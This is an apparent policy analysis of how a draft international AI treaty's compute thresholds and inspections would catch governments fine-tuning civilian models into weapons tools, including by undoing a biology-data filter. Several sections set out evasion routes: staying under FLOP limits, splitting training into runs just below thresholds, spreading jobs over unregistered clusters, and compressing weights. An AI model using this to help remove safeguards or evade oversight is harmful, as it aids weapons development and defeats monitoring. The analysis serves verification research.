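*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed proposal for an AI treaty. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote it to stop anyone from building an AI far more capable than humans. They did not aim to keep civilian models out of weapons work, so a limit that lets a conversion through is not a mistake. The draft is one of the few proposals with exact numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals, list no other with a numerical limit on further training of existing models.

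| Activity | Limit in the draft treaty | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run, including fine-tuning | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any training run | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Cluster of connected chips | More than 16 H100s' worth of computing or 1,280 gigabytes of memory | Must be in a declared site open to inspection |

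The limit on further training covers every model that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these can be downloaded. The draft would stop large modifications to these models, but it doesn't try to stop people from using them.

For a conversion, the 10^22 limit may matter more than the ban. Before starting a run above it, a government would have to hand over all the training code, give supervised access to all the training data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. A dataset about nerve agents would be hard to explain to those inspectors. A violator could avoid this review only by running the job in secret or keeping it below the limit.

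Governments would have 120 days to register their clusters and would update the register every 90 days. The draft also allows less physical access to sensitive sites, because armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want foreign inspectors in their data centres. A government would be most likely to convert a model at these sites.

### How far below the limits a conversion falls

The amount of computing in a fine-tuning job is roughly

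FLOP = 6 × weights × tokens

For the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, this gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The draft treaty would require inspectors to approve further training at about 800 times that amount and ban it at about 8,000 times. The next table applies the same number of tokens to larger models. The limit of 10^21 comes from Miotti and Wasil and is the lowest of several that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects from earlier proposals.

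| Weights in the model | FLOP to undo the filter | Distance below 10^21 | Distance below 10^22 | Distance below 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | 1.3 × 10^19 | 80 times | 800 times | 8,000 times |
| 70 billion | 1.3 × 10^20 | 8 times | 80 times | 800 times |
| 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10^21 | Already above | 5.5 times | 55 times |

A barrier would have to become stronger by these same factors for a conversion to reach the thresholds. Even a perfect barrier could not bring the smallest model's conversion up to the ban at 10^23 FLOP. Pretraining that model took less than a third of that amount, so a violator could train a replacement from scratch and stay under the limit. For the largest model, a barrier 5.5 times stronger than today's filter would raise the conversion to the level that needs approval, and one 55 times stronger would raise it to the ban. At $3.30 per 10^18 FLOP, the computing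 would cost about $33,000 at the approval level and $330,000 at the ban.

An improvement of 5.5 times is plausible. In *DETER*, suppression during pretraining multiplied the tokens needed for conversion by 20. If it did the same for a model with a trillion weights, conversion would take about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and a government would have to declare it or hide it. But *DETER* used a model a thousandth of that size and an easier test, so its result doesn't establish that the improvement would hold at the larger scale.

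The calculation also assumes that the number of tokens stays the same as models grow. The earlier extrapolation from the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues doesn't assume this, and its figures are higher. For a trillion weights, it gives about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, close to the approval level, if compute grows in proportion to model size, and about 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP, well over the ban level, at the steeper rate. The lower of these two figures is more likely.

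The formula also assumes that every weight is used for every token, which makes the estimate too high for the many very large models that use only some of their weights for each token. If a model used a tenth of its weights, the conversion would take 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, 550 times below the ban's threshold. A violator who needed ten tries would use ten times as much computing, but a limit on single runs would count each try separately.

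The memory limit is a more practical obstacle to converting the largest models. The weights of a trillion-weight model take about 2,000 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, and training needs more space. That exceeds the memory of an unregistered cluster, though the same 16 chips could do the computing in about four days. A violator could compress the weights to about 500 gigabytes and train a small add-on, but researchers have not measured how well this restores knowledge that a developer filtered out.

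A job can cross a legal limit without being visible from outside. Monitors could find the site by satellite only if the violator used something like 10,000 chips. In a month, that many chips would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, some 4,700 times the estimate for the trillion-weight model and nearly as much as the entire training of a leading 2024 model used. Even if conversion took that much compute, a patient government could run 1,000 chips for ten months instead.

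### Lower limits and ordinary fine-tuning

Negotiators could lower the limits to cover a conversion, but catching the *Deep Ignorance* attack would require a limit of about 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 can reach in less than nine hours. The draft treaty's limit is 10^22 FLOP, chosen partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and, by the draft's own estimate, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP.

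A company that trains a model on its own manuals with 305 million tokens uses the same amount of computing as a violator who restores a filtered subject with that many tokens. Inspectors therefore can't distinguish the two by the amount of computing used, and lowering the limit mainly adds innocent jobs to those they would have to check. Suppose that all 20.2 million frontier chips work at the H100's rate and that 1 per cent of their time goes into fine-tuning. If each job took 10^23 FLOP, there would be about 58 jobs a day worldwide, and inspectors could look at every one. If each took 10^20 FLOP, there would be about 58,000 a day, and a test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would produce nearly 600 false alarms a day.

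Koopmanschap and Barten list a proposal to require a licence for modifications that increase a model's abilities, however little computing they take. Such a rule would make a small unlicensed conversion illegal, but monitors would have no better chance of noticing it.

The treaty's limits will have to come down anyway. According to the draft treaty, better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year, so the clusters that monitors must watch get smaller at the same rate. After two years, the approval level would fall from 10^22 to about 10^21 FLOP, which would cover the trillion-weight conversion if the conversion did not also need less computing by then. The limit on unregistered clusters would fall from 16 chips to fewer than two.

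Nuclear negotiators faced a similar choice in 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake without visiting the site. Daley recounts that the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the US wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. An AI agreement that left out small fine-tuning jobs for the same reason would stay within what monitors can see, but it would permit most conversions.

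### Splitting the job

A stronger barrier could raise the compute that a conversion needs up to the limits, but a government could then split the training into several runs. It could stop each run just below 10^22 FLOP, save the weights and start the next run from them. Eleven such runs would total more than 10^23 FLOP. To prevent this, a treaty would have to count all the training that a model and its predecessors had received, and inspectors would need a record of which earlier models each model was trained from.

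A government could also spread a single run over several sites. One unregistered cluster of 16 chips would need about 220 days for 10^23 FLOP. Twenty such clusters, with about $10 million worth of chips in total, would need 11 days, plus the time lost in exchanging results. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. The draft treaty forbids networking small clusters to get round the rules, so the difficulty is finding out when someone does it. Daley calls a hidden cluster a detection problem and a divided run a problem of accounting and attribution, because each part may look harmless to whoever is watching it.

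### People, purchases and field tests

Monitors can look for evidence other than computing. Nuclear inspectors and intelligence agencies also follow purchases, talk to people and watch tests. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well this has worked. The strongest verification systems had no known major failures, and they detected the few serious violations that governments are known to have attempted. An earlier system concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened it after Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Inspectors can now use tips from national intelligence agencies to decide which undeclared sites to investigate.

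The equivalent early signs of an AI conversion are weak. A ministry may already own the documents it needs on a filtered subject. Few purchases would stand out, since civilian work uses the same chips and software. Hiring is a better clue, and Daley expects analysts to combine it with publications, electricity use and supply-chain data. But a conversion might need only a handful of engineers, and AI agents can do part of their work.

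Insiders could still reveal a small project that no sensor would notice. Wasil and colleagues point to the American programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million after reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. But money may not be enough to persuade someone who risks prison for exposing a secret military project, and a government can cut its staff off from the inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews with employees, so that meeting an inspector doesn't mark anyone out as an informer. Interviews work best in large organisations, because a government can fill a small team with loyal people.

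The most visible part of a conversion usually comes after the model is ready. Most of Hickey's convertibility cost arises at this stage, when engineers connect the model to military systems and test it. A model built to guide missiles has to fly in test missiles, and the US and the Soviet Union used radar to track each other's test flights. Under the START I treaty of 1991, they also shared nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during tests. An international network of about 300 stations monitors for nuclear explosions by recording shock waves and sampling the air.

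Fitting a model into an air-defence system and testing it takes as long for an unprotected model as for a protected one. Suppose that this takes 18 months and that other governments have a 5 per cent chance of noticing in each month. They then have a 60 per cent chance of finding out before the system is ready. A barrier to conversion that added a month would raise that to 62 per cent. Watching the tests would also catch a government that trained its own model or ordered one without safeguards, which no barrier can do.

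Field tests show that a drone can find its target without a pilot, but not which model steers it or whether that model began as a civilian product. They also come late in the conversion, though normally before the weapon enters service, so other governments would still have some warning.

Planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations need no test range. An army can try out a planning model on old exercises in an ordinary office. If undoing a safeguard takes a day, other governments have well under a 1 per cent chance of noticing, assuming the same 5 per cent chance per month. A barrier that lengthened the work to a month would raise that to 5 per cent, a much larger relative gain than for air defence but still a poor chance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* discusses software that would scan everything people ask of AI models at monitored sites, which might reveal such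 uses. But users could disguise their requests, and no army is likely to let a rival's software read its plans.

Weapon design falls between these cases. A model can give advice on a nerve agent in any office, but somebody then has to buy the ingredients, make the agent and handle it safely. The Chemical Weapons Convention already covers that stage. Its members have declared 97 former production sites, and it allows short-notice inspections of suspect sites. Biological weapons have no standing inspection system, and a laboratory can be small and look like any other. Monitors would therefore have the least to observe in biological weapons, the field covered by the filter in *Deep Ignorance*.
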